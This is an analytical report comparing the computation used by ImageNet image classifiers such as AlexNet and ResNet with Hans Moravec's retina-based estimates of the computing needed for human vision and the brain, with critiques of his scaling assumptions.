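# ImageNet classifiers compared with retina-based estimates of the computing needed for human vision

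## What is being compared, and in what units?

Since the 1970s researchers have tried to estimate how much computing the human brain does, usually to guess when machines would match it. Vision is a natural starting point because physiologists understand the eye better than most of the brain, and engineers have already programmed computers to do some of the same work. In one classic estimate, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with robot vision programs that detect edges and movement (*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998). He put the retina's work at about 1,000 million computer instructions per second, then scaled that figure up by size to estimate the computing done by the whole brain.

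In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that their program had failed on 4.94% of the photographs in the ImageNet test, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. As far as they knew, it was the first program to beat the human figure.

Moravec estimated the hardware needed for human vision when no program could do what the visual system does. The Microsoft number is a test score, and obtaining it required no theory of the brain. If a program had human-level vision, researchers could count the operations it performs and compare the total with Moravec's estimate. The Microsoft program allows this comparison only if its test score really stands for human-level vision. Otherwise, its operation count measures the work of sorting photographs and is weak evidence about eyes or brains.

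Even if the result is sound, a working vision program shows only an amount of computing that is enough, and a more efficient program might need much less. Carlsmith (2020) explains this limit with an analogy in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough to cross the river, but not the fewest that would do.

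### What an image classifier does

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. The main ones discussed here are AlexNet (2012, from Toronto), VGG (2014, from Oxford) and ResNet (2015, from Microsoft). Their input is usually a square crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Their output is 1,000 scores, one per label, which add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The classifier does not estimate how far away an object is, follow it when it moves, or output a label that is not on the list.

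All three are neural networks. The basic unit, an artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. In AlexNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*), that function replaces negative totals with zero. The neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

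In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only one small patch, and neurons at different positions share a set of weights called a filter. The filter slides across the image and gives a high output wherever the patch underneath resembles its pattern. AlexNet's first layer slides 96 filters over the crop in steps of 4 pixels, and each filter is 11 pixels by 11 pixels by 3 colours. Applying one filter at one position therefore takes 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 multiplications and about as many additions. Krizhevsky and colleagues count roughly a quarter of a million neurons in this layer, so the first layer alone takes on the order of 100 million multiplications per picture. The 96 filters together hold fewer than 35,000 weights, so the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much computation it does per picture.

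After training, most first-layer filters in the Microsoft networks of February 2015 detected edges and textures, which is close to the function Moravec attributed to the retina. Later layers combine these features into larger, more specific patterns. The final layer is fully connected, so each of its neurons takes input from every output of the previous layer. AlexNet has three fully connected layers after its five convolutional ones.

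A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from pixels to the thousand scores. For these networks, it takes the same amount of computation for any picture of a given size, whether easy or hard to classify.

Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. For each batch of labelled pictures, the computer does a forward pass, compares the scores with the correct labels, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch.

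### ImageNet and top-5 error

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that paid internet workers checked and sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. The benchmark uses 1,000 of those categories, including 120 dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that used it. From 2012 on, entrants trained their classifiers on 1,281,167 pictures and had 50,000 more to check their progress. The organisers scored the classifiers on another 100,000 pictures, whose labels they kept secret.

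Each photograph carries a single label even when it shows several things, because labelling every object in a million pictures would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A program that answers "apple" has correctly named an object in the picture, but its answer does not match the label. The organisers therefore let each program give five answers per picture and counted a success if any of them matched. If the five answers, in order of score, are apple, strawberry, lemon, fig and pomegranate, the program succeeds under this top-5 rule but fails under the stricter top-1 rule, which counts only the first answer. A list without "strawberry" fails under both rules.

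Top-5 error is the share of pictures on which all five answers miss. In symbols, for N test pictures:

top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is 0 if the j-th answer for picture i matches the label and 1 otherwise. Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%. The error of the contest's winning entry fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet) and 3.57% in 2015 (ResNet).

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes ResNet as the first network to beat the human score. The February 2015 network did so some months earlier, but it was never a contest entry, so it doesn't appear in lists of yearly winners. In this report, "the 2015 claim" means the claim about the February network.

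### From the retina to the visual cortex

Light falls on the retina's light-sensitive cells, which feed horizontal and bipolar cells. The signal then passes through amacrine cells to the ganglion cells, the retina's only output. The retina is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and Moravec puts its neuron count at about 100 million. Only about a million of these are ganglion cells. Their fibres form the optic nerve, and each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, mainly about differences in light across space or over time.

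The optic nerve connects to the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. The visual cortex's first and largest region is V1, the primary visual cortex. Carlsmith roughly estimates that V1 holds 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons and that the whole visual cortex holds 1% to 10%.

The retina prepares the visual signal, and recognition happens later in the visual system. A classifier can therefore be compared with two different numbers. The retina estimate is Moravec's figure for a single retina, about 10⁹ instructions per second. A visual-system estimate is any figure for the whole of vision scaled up from the retina estimate. A classifier does some of the retina's work and some of the cortex's, so a visual-system estimate is the fairer comparison, though it is also less reliable.

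### Instructions, FLOP and multiply-adds

Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of an ordinary processor. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* gives the examples of adding two 10-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. A speed of 1,000 MIPS is 10⁹ instructions per second.

People who work on neural networks count FLOP instead. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures how fast a computer does it. In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) point out that researchers regularly confuse the two, since many write "FLOPS" for both.

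Instructions can't be converted exactly into FLOPs. Some instructions, such as storing a result, do no arithmetic, so a program that performs a billion additions executes well over a billion instructions. But on newer processors a single instruction can set off many multiplications at once, which reduces the number of instructions per operation. A MIPS rating also depends on what the machine is running. Wikipedia's *Millions of instructions per second* notes that different instructions take different times, and that makers have often quoted peak speeds that realistic programs never reach. *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters* (2023) observes that floating-point operations tend to be slower than other kinds.

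Moravec was not strict about units. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* gives his figure for the whole brain in "arithmetic operations" per second, and Carlsmith restates the retina estimate in "calculations". It is practical to treat one instruction as about one FLOP, but a twofold or threefold difference between a classifier and an estimate then means nothing, and a tenfold difference deserves some suspicion.

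The term FLOP is also ambiguous. Nearly all the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total. Chip makers count this multiply-add as two operations, while many vision researchers count it as one and still call the result FLOP. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNet, gives a figure of 3.6 billion "FLOPs (multiply-adds)" for a 34-layer network, which is 7.2 billion by the chip makers' count.

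Comparisons can easily mix counts of FLOP with counts of multiply-adds. Desislavov and colleagues list the small classifier EfficientNet-B1 at 1.4 billion FLOP per image, while Carlsmith puts EfficientNet-B2, the next size up, at about 1 billion. The larger network needs more computation, so the first figure most likely counts each multiply-add as two operations and the second counts it as one. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) found published counts for the same network that differed by a factor of two to four.

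From here on, this report counts a multiply-add as 2 FLOP and doubles figures from papers that count it as 1. This makes the classifier figures consistent with the retina-based estimates, because computer speeds in FLOP/s already follow this rule, and Moravec's instructions are single steps, so an addition and a multiplication would ordinarily be two of them. Current work such as *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) also uses this rule. Counts of this kind often leave out the simple function at the end of each neuron. This hardly affects the total, since a neuron in AlexNet's first layer, for example, does about 726 FLOP of multiplying and adding before applying that function.

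### From cost per image to cost per second

A classifier's computation is measured per image and the retina's is estimated per second, so comparing them requires choosing how many images the classifier should handle each second. This report uses ten. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second, and Carlsmith takes ten a second as roughly the rate at which people can recognise pictures. At that rate, a network that needs 2 billion FLOP per image needs 20 billion (2 × 10¹⁰) FLOP/s.

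The retina does not deliver frames, so ten per second is a convention. The choice does not affect the ratio, because Moravec's own figure contains the same factor of ten, and using thirty instead would triple both sides. The difference in image size remains, since Moravec's images have a million points each and a 224-by-224 crop has 50,176 pixels, about a twentieth as many.

The computing used to classify an image can be counted in two ways. Single-crop compute is the amount needed for one forward pass of one network on one crop of the image. The full test procedure includes all the computation used to produce a published score, which can be ten times as much or far more. AlexNet's designers averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test picture: the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each. The Microsoft team of February 2015 combined six networks and ran them at several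 image sizes.

### Running a network and training it

Training a network takes much more computation than running it. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. Each of the large Microsoft networks took three to four weeks on four or eight processors and went through the training set about 80 times. In total, each network processed about 100 million images, counting repeats, with a forward and a backward pass for each.

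The comparison with Moravec leaves out training because his figure covers only how fast a computer must be to do the retina's work once somebody has written the program. He expected learning to happen separately, on large factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, which would do it once and pass the result on to every copy. Classifiers fit that description well, but the visual cortex fits it less well because it keeps learning while it works. An estimate for the whole visual system therefore includes some machinery for learning that a finished classifier doesn't need.

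## How did Moravec arrive at 1,000 MIPS for the retina, and does the figure hold up?

The retina estimate is a product of three numbers. Moravec took the million fibres of the optic nerve and treated each one as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. He then allowed 100 computer instructions per report and ten reports a second:

10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

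The 1,000 MIPS figure estimates the computing needed to do the retina's job. Divided among the retina's 100 million neurons, it comes to ten instructions per neuron per second, which is far too few to simulate a nerve cell. Moravec did not intend to simulate individual neurons. His figures are for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together.

### Where the three factors come from

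The figure of one million fibres comes from anatomy and is not in dispute. Virgili and Marre (2025) use the same figure in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*.

The ten reports a second come from human perception. As Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, people stop being able to tell separate pictures apart at about ten a second. But Moravec also notes in his 1988 book that people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. The retina must pass that flicker on for people to see it, so ten is a low rate for the retina itself. At 50 a second the total becomes 5 × 10⁹, though a classifier's rate would then rise to match.

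The 100 instructions come from Moravec's experience of programming robots to see. He later raised the number in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), which puts a well-coded detection at "a few hundred" instructions and the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS". At 300 instructions per detection, the total is 3 × 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1.5 × 10¹⁰ with the faster rate. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the researchers Carlsmith interviewed, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate, and simple arithmetic supports them. A basic edge detector takes a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels, and a 7-by-7 patch needs 49 multiply-adds, or 98 FLOP.

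Even so, this is the weakest of the three factors, because it depends on what signal each fibre is supposed to carry. The Stanford neurobiologist Stephen Baccus described the retina to Carlsmith as a device with a 100-megapixel input and a 1-megapixel output (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020*, 2020). That makes 100 light-sensitive cells per fibre, so Moravec's budget allows one instruction per cell. In bright light only the 5 million or so cones matter, so the budget allows 20 instructions per cone. This looks reasonable for daylight but small for night vision, unless the program can pool the signals from the night-vision cells before any other processing.

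### What the retina does besides finding edges and movement

Moravec's calculation has two kinds of detection in it. Physiologists now distinguish far more kinds of ganglion cell than that: about 20 in humans, and 23 to 32 in macaques by the count Virgili and Marre cite. Carlsmith lists four functions that the calculation leaves out:

- **Anticipating motion.** Light-sensitive cells are slow, so activity in the retina ought to trail behind a moving object. Some ganglion cells instead fire near the object's leading edge.
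- **Signalling a missing stimulus.** After a regular series of flashes, some cells respond when a flash fails to arrive. The response comes at the moment the flash was due, and it is larger than the response to an actual flash, as *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) describes.
- **Adapting to light.** Daylight and darkness differ by about nine orders of magnitude, while a neuron's firing rate covers only about two. The retina has to keep resetting its sensitivity.
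- **Suppressing vision during saccades**, the quick jumps of the eye that smear the image across the retina for tens of milliseconds.

Some ganglion cells respond to an object that moves differently from its background but stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Others respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one.

These omissions would be serious if each function needed expensive machinery of its own. The Caltech neuroscientist Markus Meister gives reasons to doubt that in *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025). He argues that one fairly simple circuit model, with different settings, accounts for most of what the cells do. In simplified form:

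Bᵢ = Σ K × S

G = Σᵢ wᵢ N(Bᵢ)

S is the light at each point and each recent moment. Each bipolar cell i takes a weighted sum of that light, using a filter K. The function N then cuts off negative values, and the ganglion cell's output G is a weighted sum of the results. When inhibition matters, amacrine cells add more terms of the same form.

Much of the model's behaviour depends on the cut-off. When a fine pattern shifts inside the patch that a ganglion cell covers, while the total light stays the same, some bipolar cells become more active and others less. These changes would cancel if the ganglion cell simply added them up, but N passes on only the increases, so the cell fires. Meister uses the same components to explain motion anticipation, sensitivity to approaching objects and the silence during whole-scene movement.

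The extra functions therefore mostly change the weights in the computation and add some terms. They do not add fibres, since the million fibres already include every type of ganglion cell. Light adaptation is a separate process, but Meister told Carlsmith that three equations per receptor capture it about 80% correctly, and that the filtering would probably still require most of the computing.

Virgili and Marre are less confident that the retina is almost understood. Much of the evidence comes from spots, bars and gratings, and they report that models of natural moving scenes seem to need at least three layers of filtering. That would increase the computing needed, though a third layer might not add much.

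### Networks that predict ganglion-cell firing

Another way to estimate the computing needed to match the retina is to train a neural network on recordings from real retinas and count its operations. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reported that such networks predicted retinal firing markedly better than earlier models, for both random patterns and natural images. Carlsmith calculated how much computing two of these networks would need at the scale of a whole retina, and both estimates were thousands of times higher than Moravec's.

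Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network on ganglion cells from salamanders. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses to natural scenes, where the retina's own reliability was about 0.8. The network's input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over the last 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. Baccus, a co-author, gave Carlsmith the count for one time step:

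- Layer 1: (40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 ≈ 1.87 × 10⁸ FLOP
- Layer 2: (8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1) × 26 × 26 × 8 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁷ FLOP
- Layer 3: 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 = 10,816 FLOP for each ganglion cell

In layer 1, for example, each filter covers 15 by 15 pixels and 40 time steps. Each of those inputs takes 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the cut-off function adds 1 more for each output. The layer has 8 filters, each applied at 36 by 36 positions. The total for all layers is 1.97 × 10⁸ FLOP per step, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 100 steps a second.

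That is the computation needed to predict one cell, but each additional cell adds computation only in layer 3. Baccus could imagine the same network predicting 2,500 cells, one per input pixel, using 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, or **10¹³ FLOP/s** for a million cells. The result depends heavily on how many cells share the network. The experiments recorded 5 to 15 cells at a time, and with ten cells per network the same method gives 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he has no clear idea which number to choose.

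Batty and colleagues (2017) worked with primate cells and a recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its previous outputs back in as inputs. It captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain. Each step covers 0.83 milliseconds:

- Layer 1: (31 × 31 pixels + 50 previous outputs) × 50 units = 50,550 multiply-adds
- Layer 2: (50 inputs + 50 previous outputs) × 50 units = 5,000 multiply-adds

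Together these total about 111,000 FLOP per step. (Carlsmith's note gives 48,050 for layer 1, which leaves out the previous outputs, but this doesn't change his rounded total of 10⁵.) At about 1,200 steps a second, the network needs roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes a separate network for each ganglion cell and gets **10¹⁴ FLOP/s** for the retina. He was also unsure how the computation scales here, and sharing a network between cells would lower the estimate.

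Both figures could also be too low. The networks took small black-and-white inputs, covered a narrow range of scenes, and had no mechanism for adapting to light. Baccus's group also had not checked whether their network reproduced the correlations between neighbouring cells, which most specialists think carry information.

### Is predicting spikes the retina's job?

These networks predict when particular cells fire, which is a stricter task than finding edges and movement, as Moravec's program would. A robot can use an edge detector that doesn't reproduce the timing of any cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that travel along the optic nerve.

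Neuroscientists have a good reason to set the stricter task. The brain receives nothing from the eye except those spikes, so a model that gets them right has captured everything the retina contributes. Meister defines the goal of retina modelling this way, and Baccus said that such a model would suffice almost by definition. But matching every spike may not be necessary, since much of the detail may make no difference to what a person sees. Baccus also pointed out that the usual scores don't measure what a signal means, so a model that missed a tiger in the bushes might lose very little on its correlation.

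The networks' size is also poor evidence about the retina, because their designers wanted accuracy and had no need to limit computation. Layer 1 of the salamander network accounts for 95% of the computation, and one of its filters takes 18,000 FLOP at each position. Applying a 15-by-15 spatial filter to each new frame and then a separate filter to the last 40 results would take 265 multiply-adds, or 530 FLOP, about a thirty-fourth as much. A single filter split in this way cannot pick out movement in one direction, so some of the extra computation may be useful, but probably not all of it.

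Carlsmith compares the salamander network with EfficientNet-B2, a small image classifier that needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The salamander network needs about as much to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to a 50-by-50 patch, while the classifier processes a much larger colour picture, presumably detects some edges along the way, and identifies the object. Carlsmith also finds it surprising that the retina's other functions could multiply the computation needed by 10,000 or 100,000 if Moravec is right about edges and movement. He treats the network figures as weak evidence, which seems right.

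A network can even predict a retinal response correctly while using a different mechanism from the retina's. When researchers analyzed a network that reproduced the missing-flash response, its structure suggested that the response came from bipolar cells with different timings converging on one ganglion cell. Virgili and Marre report that later work, published in 2024, traced the response instead to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory connections weaken with use. The number of operations such a network performs therefore need not match the number the retina performs.

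### What the retina specialists told Carlsmith

Carlsmith asked three retina researchers how much computing it would take to do the retina's work. Meister was the most optimistic about simple models. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), he said that compact models, which treat each neuron as a single point, predict the retina's output well and explain about 80% of the variance for natural scenes. A full model would need at most one such unit per cell, and probably fewer. People with artificial retinas remain functionally blind, but Meister attributed this to the implant's connection to the nerve rather than to the models, because each electrode stimulates many nerve fibres at once and surgeons can't know in advance which ones.

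Baccus largely agreed. He thought a fairly small network would probably be enough, with something like one filter and threshold for each cell between the receptors and the optic nerve, or one for every two or three of those cells. He put their number at about 10 million. At Moravec's 100 operations per unit, 10 million units would need roughly 10¹⁰ operations per second if they updated ten times a second, and roughly 10¹¹ if they updated every 10 milliseconds, as Baccus's own network does. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, separately estimated at least 10¹⁰ by counting one multiplication for each of about a billion synapses, 12 times a second.

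E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, was more cautious. "We are not that close" to reproducing the retina's code, he said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020). His laboratory had recorded some 50 billion spikes from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might not be enough, because nobody can show a retina every possible scene. Retinas also differ between species and individuals. He still expected an adequate model to be possible, perhaps as a neural network that nobody fully understands. A large network would also be a practical problem for him, because it uses a lot of power for a device that a patient has to wear or carry in the eye.

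Chichilnisky's doubts are mostly about accuracy and missing data. They leave room for a higher figure than Baccus's, but they don't point to one.

### Retina models since 2023

Work since those interviews has mostly strengthened the case for models that need little computation. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded how the retinas of marmosets (small monkeys) responded to natural movies. Their model filters the recent light over time, then measures the average brightness of the patch each cell covers and how much the brightness varies within it. It combines these two numbers and converts the result into a firing rate. The model predicted responses better than models that use average brightness alone, by a margin that depended on the cell type, and a standard model with many separate subunits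 did no better. The paper counts parameters, not operations, so it gives no direct figure for the retina, but the model clearly needs little arithmetic.

Modellers can add adaptation to artificial neural networks. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation* (2024) tested networks on 57 primate ganglion cells, using movies with large and rapid changes in light. Predictions improved when the network included a stage that imitated adaptation in the light-sensitive cells.

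The most useful recent evidence on speed comes from engineers trying to build artificial retinas for cameras. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (Lewandowski, Marcireau and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares each point with its surroundings, adjusts its sensitivity to contrast, and produces spikes for brightening and dimming. On a 70-watt laptop graphics processor, the model handled more than 30,000 frames a second at 256 by 256 pixels, not counting the time to move data in and out. That is about 2 billion pixels a second, 200 times the 10 million that Moravec assigned to the retina. *Neuromorphic Retina* (2025) describes a similar design that covers all the retina's layers on a reprogrammable chip.

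Lewandowski and colleagues give no operation count, but their algorithm is short enough to make a rough estimate. It blurs the image three times, which takes about 300 FLOP per pixel in total if each blur covers a 7-by-7 window, and the remaining steps add about 50. Processing a million pixels at ten frames a second would therefore take 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, close to the rate implied by Moravec's "few hundred" instructions. At 200 frames a second, the top of the range in which their sensor chip works well in ordinary indoor light, it would take 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

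This is a simplified retina with two kinds of output, whereas a human eye has about 20, and its makers tested it on camera tasks rather than against recordings from cells. It supports Moravec's estimate for detecting edges and movement but leaves open how much computing the retina's other functions need. For the full range of functions at ten updates a second, 10¹⁰ is a better guess than 10⁹, and it could still be several times too low. The figures of 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ are the computing two particular networks would need if they were copied across a whole retina, and nobody has shown that the retina's work requires that much.

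## How much computing did the same reasoning assign to the whole human visual system?

The retina estimate of 10⁹ instructions per second leaves out recognition, which happens in the cortex. Moravec published a figure for vision as a whole in the 1970s. His later work extrapolates directly from the retina to the entire brain, so an estimate for the visual system has to be derived from the whole-brain figure.

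### A cortex a thousand operations deep

In 1976 Moravec was at Stanford, writing a program that used a television camera to steer a vehicle around obstacles. The program took several minutes to process each picture on a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories at the time, and he wanted to know how far the computer fell short of a human being. He set out the arithmetic in an essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), and repeated it in a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978).

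He began with the brain. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated the image as a million pixels, arriving ten times a second. He then took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as edge detection, to the image. He assumed that this tissue computes as intensively as the retina does, with each layer passing a more abstract picture on to the next. That gives:

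1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10,000 million-pixel operations per second

For the computer, he chose a simple operation that subtracts from each pixel the average brightness around it. Carefully hand-written code needed at least 10 seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds, so:

10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds = 1.6 million PDP-10s

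Moravec reduced this to 100,000 machines, because a general-purpose computer can skip operations in parts of the picture that don't need them. He described the reduction, which works out at a factor of 16, as an order of magnitude and gave no calculation for it.

The essay assumes a PDP-10 executes about one instruction per microsecond, or 1 MIPS. That puts the visual system at 1.6 × 10¹² instructions per second before the reduction and **10¹¹** after it. Both figures are slightly high, because Moravec later rated the machine at just under 1 MIPS.

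At that speed, a computer executes 160 million instructions in 160 seconds, or 160 per pixel. The later retina estimate uses 100 instructions per detection, so Moravec was already assuming nearly the same number for a simple visual operation. Running one layer ten times a second takes 1.6 × 10⁹ instructions per second. The 1970s figure is in effect the retina estimate multiplied by a thousand.

The factor of a thousand is the weak point of this estimate. It can't be literally right, because the human cortex is only 2 to 3 millimetres thick, and a thousandth of that is thinner than the body of a single neuron. It makes more sense as a guess at how much more processing the cortex does than one layer of the retina. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, which would be 1 to 10 billion cells, or 10 to 100 times as many as the retina has. The reduced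 figure of 10¹¹ is about 60 times the computing needed for one layer, so it fits the modern cell counts better than the full figure does.

### An early objection

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. His computer files include *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). The writer, presumably McCarthy, doubted the essay's conclusions and wanted a larger reduction than 16.

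A slow computer can do everything a fast one does if it runs for long enough. At Moravec's own rates, a thousand operations on one picture would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model of the PDP-10 would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture over a weekend.

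Moravec's account of his own work partly answers the objection. He often had to process tens of pictures to find out whether a change to his program had helped. At 44 hours each, thirty pictures would take almost eight weeks, and a researcher who waits that long for each result will not develop much of a program. Slow hardware could therefore prevent people from finding the right software, even if it could run that software once they had it. But the objection is right about the number itself, which is only an estimate of speed. In 1976 nobody had a program that would have recognised objects as people do at any speed.

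### Counting states instead of operations

Moravec also tried a measure that did not depend on any vision program. He defined computing power as

CP = log₂ N / t

where N is the number of different states a machine could move to next and t is the time the move takes. In one microsecond a PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which comes to 27 million bits per second. He lowered this to 8.5 million, mainly because many different sequences of instructions end in the same result. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each free to fire or stay silent in any millisecond, and got 4 × 10¹³ bits per second.

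Moravec's 1978 chart places human vision between 10¹² and 10¹³ bits per second, or 2.5% to 25% of its figure for the whole brain. That equals the output of roughly 120,000 to 1.2 million PDP-10s, which agrees well with the count of visual operations. But he may have used that count to place vision on the chart, so the agreement proves little. The measure also includes every pattern of firing the brain could produce, whether or not it does anything useful. He dropped this approach in the 1980s.

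### From the retina to the brain by neuron count

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children*, which appeared in 1988. He started this time from the known functions of the retina and multiplied up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). The result was ten trillion operations per second:

10⁹ for the retina × 10,000 = **10¹³** for the brain

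A ratio of 10,000 is hard to reconcile with the neuron counts he gave later. His 1998 article gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. That is a ratio of 1,000, which would make the brain figure 10¹². A ratio of 10,000 would require about a trillion neurons in the brain.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation a year after the book, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989). He allowed about 100 additions for the signal on each optic-nerve fibre, repeated 100 times a second, which gave 10¹⁰ operations per second for the retina. He estimated that the brain has 10¹⁰ to 10¹² nerve cells, 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and so needs 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. With the modern count of about 10¹¹ neurons, his method gives 10¹³, the same as Moravec's figure, because his estimate for the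 retina is ten times Moravec's and his ratio of brain to retina is a tenth of Moravec's.

The two estimates, which Merkle described as in good agreement, are not independent. Merkle thanks Moravec and cites the vision researcher Tom Binford for the rate of 100 a second, and Moravec had thanked Binford for help with the 1976 essay.

### From the retina to the brain by volume

For his next book, *Robot*, Moravec changed the method. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than neurons in the retina, so he compared the volume of tissue. He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

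10⁹ × 100,000 = **10¹⁴** instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS

This comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, compared with ten for each neuron in the retina. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that an average brain neuron does as much computing as a hundred retinal neurons.

In 2000 Moravec restated the conversion by weight, at about 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue, or 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain. He called it a "risky extrapolation" that would have to do until someone found a better one.

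Moravec also used chess to check his estimate for the brain. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, or a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The comparison is very weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been 10 million MIPS, an efficiency of about a third would have fit just as well.

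A more basic problem is that the factor of 100,000 implies far too small a retina. Its volume would be 0.015 cubic centimetres, which at Moravec's thickness of half a millimetre is a patch about 5 or 6 millimetres across. The human retina lines most of the inside of an eyeball more than two centimetres wide. Its area is about 11 square centimetres, whereas Moravec's article gives "less than a centimeter square". At half a millimetre thick, it would have a volume of about half a cubic centimetre, and the brain would be only about 3,000 times as large. Moravec's method then gives 3 × 10¹² for the brain, less than his earlier figure from neuron counts.

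### Sandberg's objection

The journal that published the 1998 article also published readers' responses and Moravec's replies as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of how to emulate a whole brain, thought there that the brain estimates looked fairly robust but objected to how Moravec had scaled up from the retina.

Sandberg argued that the volumes of the retina and the cortex can't be compared because the retina is unusual tissue. It is highly optimised and regular in structure, and it has to be a flat sheet to detect light. The cortex looks more like a dense three-dimensional network, which could pack in much more computing. He therefore went back to comparing numbers of neurons. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² and the retina has 10⁸, so the ratio is 1,000 to 10,000.

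Multiplying the retina estimate by Sandberg's ratios of 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. By this calculation, Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is 10 to 100 times too large, but Sandberg concluded that it might be too small by the same factor.

He also made a separate calculation that gave a higher number. He grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of about 100, rounded this to 10⁸ columns, and assumed each one was linked to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

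Moravec replied that volume was a much better guide. Two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron twice their size, and evolution can produce either. He therefore expected evolution to get as much computing as possible out of a given volume of tissue, however many cells it contained. One neuron with 10,000 connections might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 connections each. He also did not think Sandberg's spike counts measured computation well, because a brain may need a lot of switching to produce a modest result.

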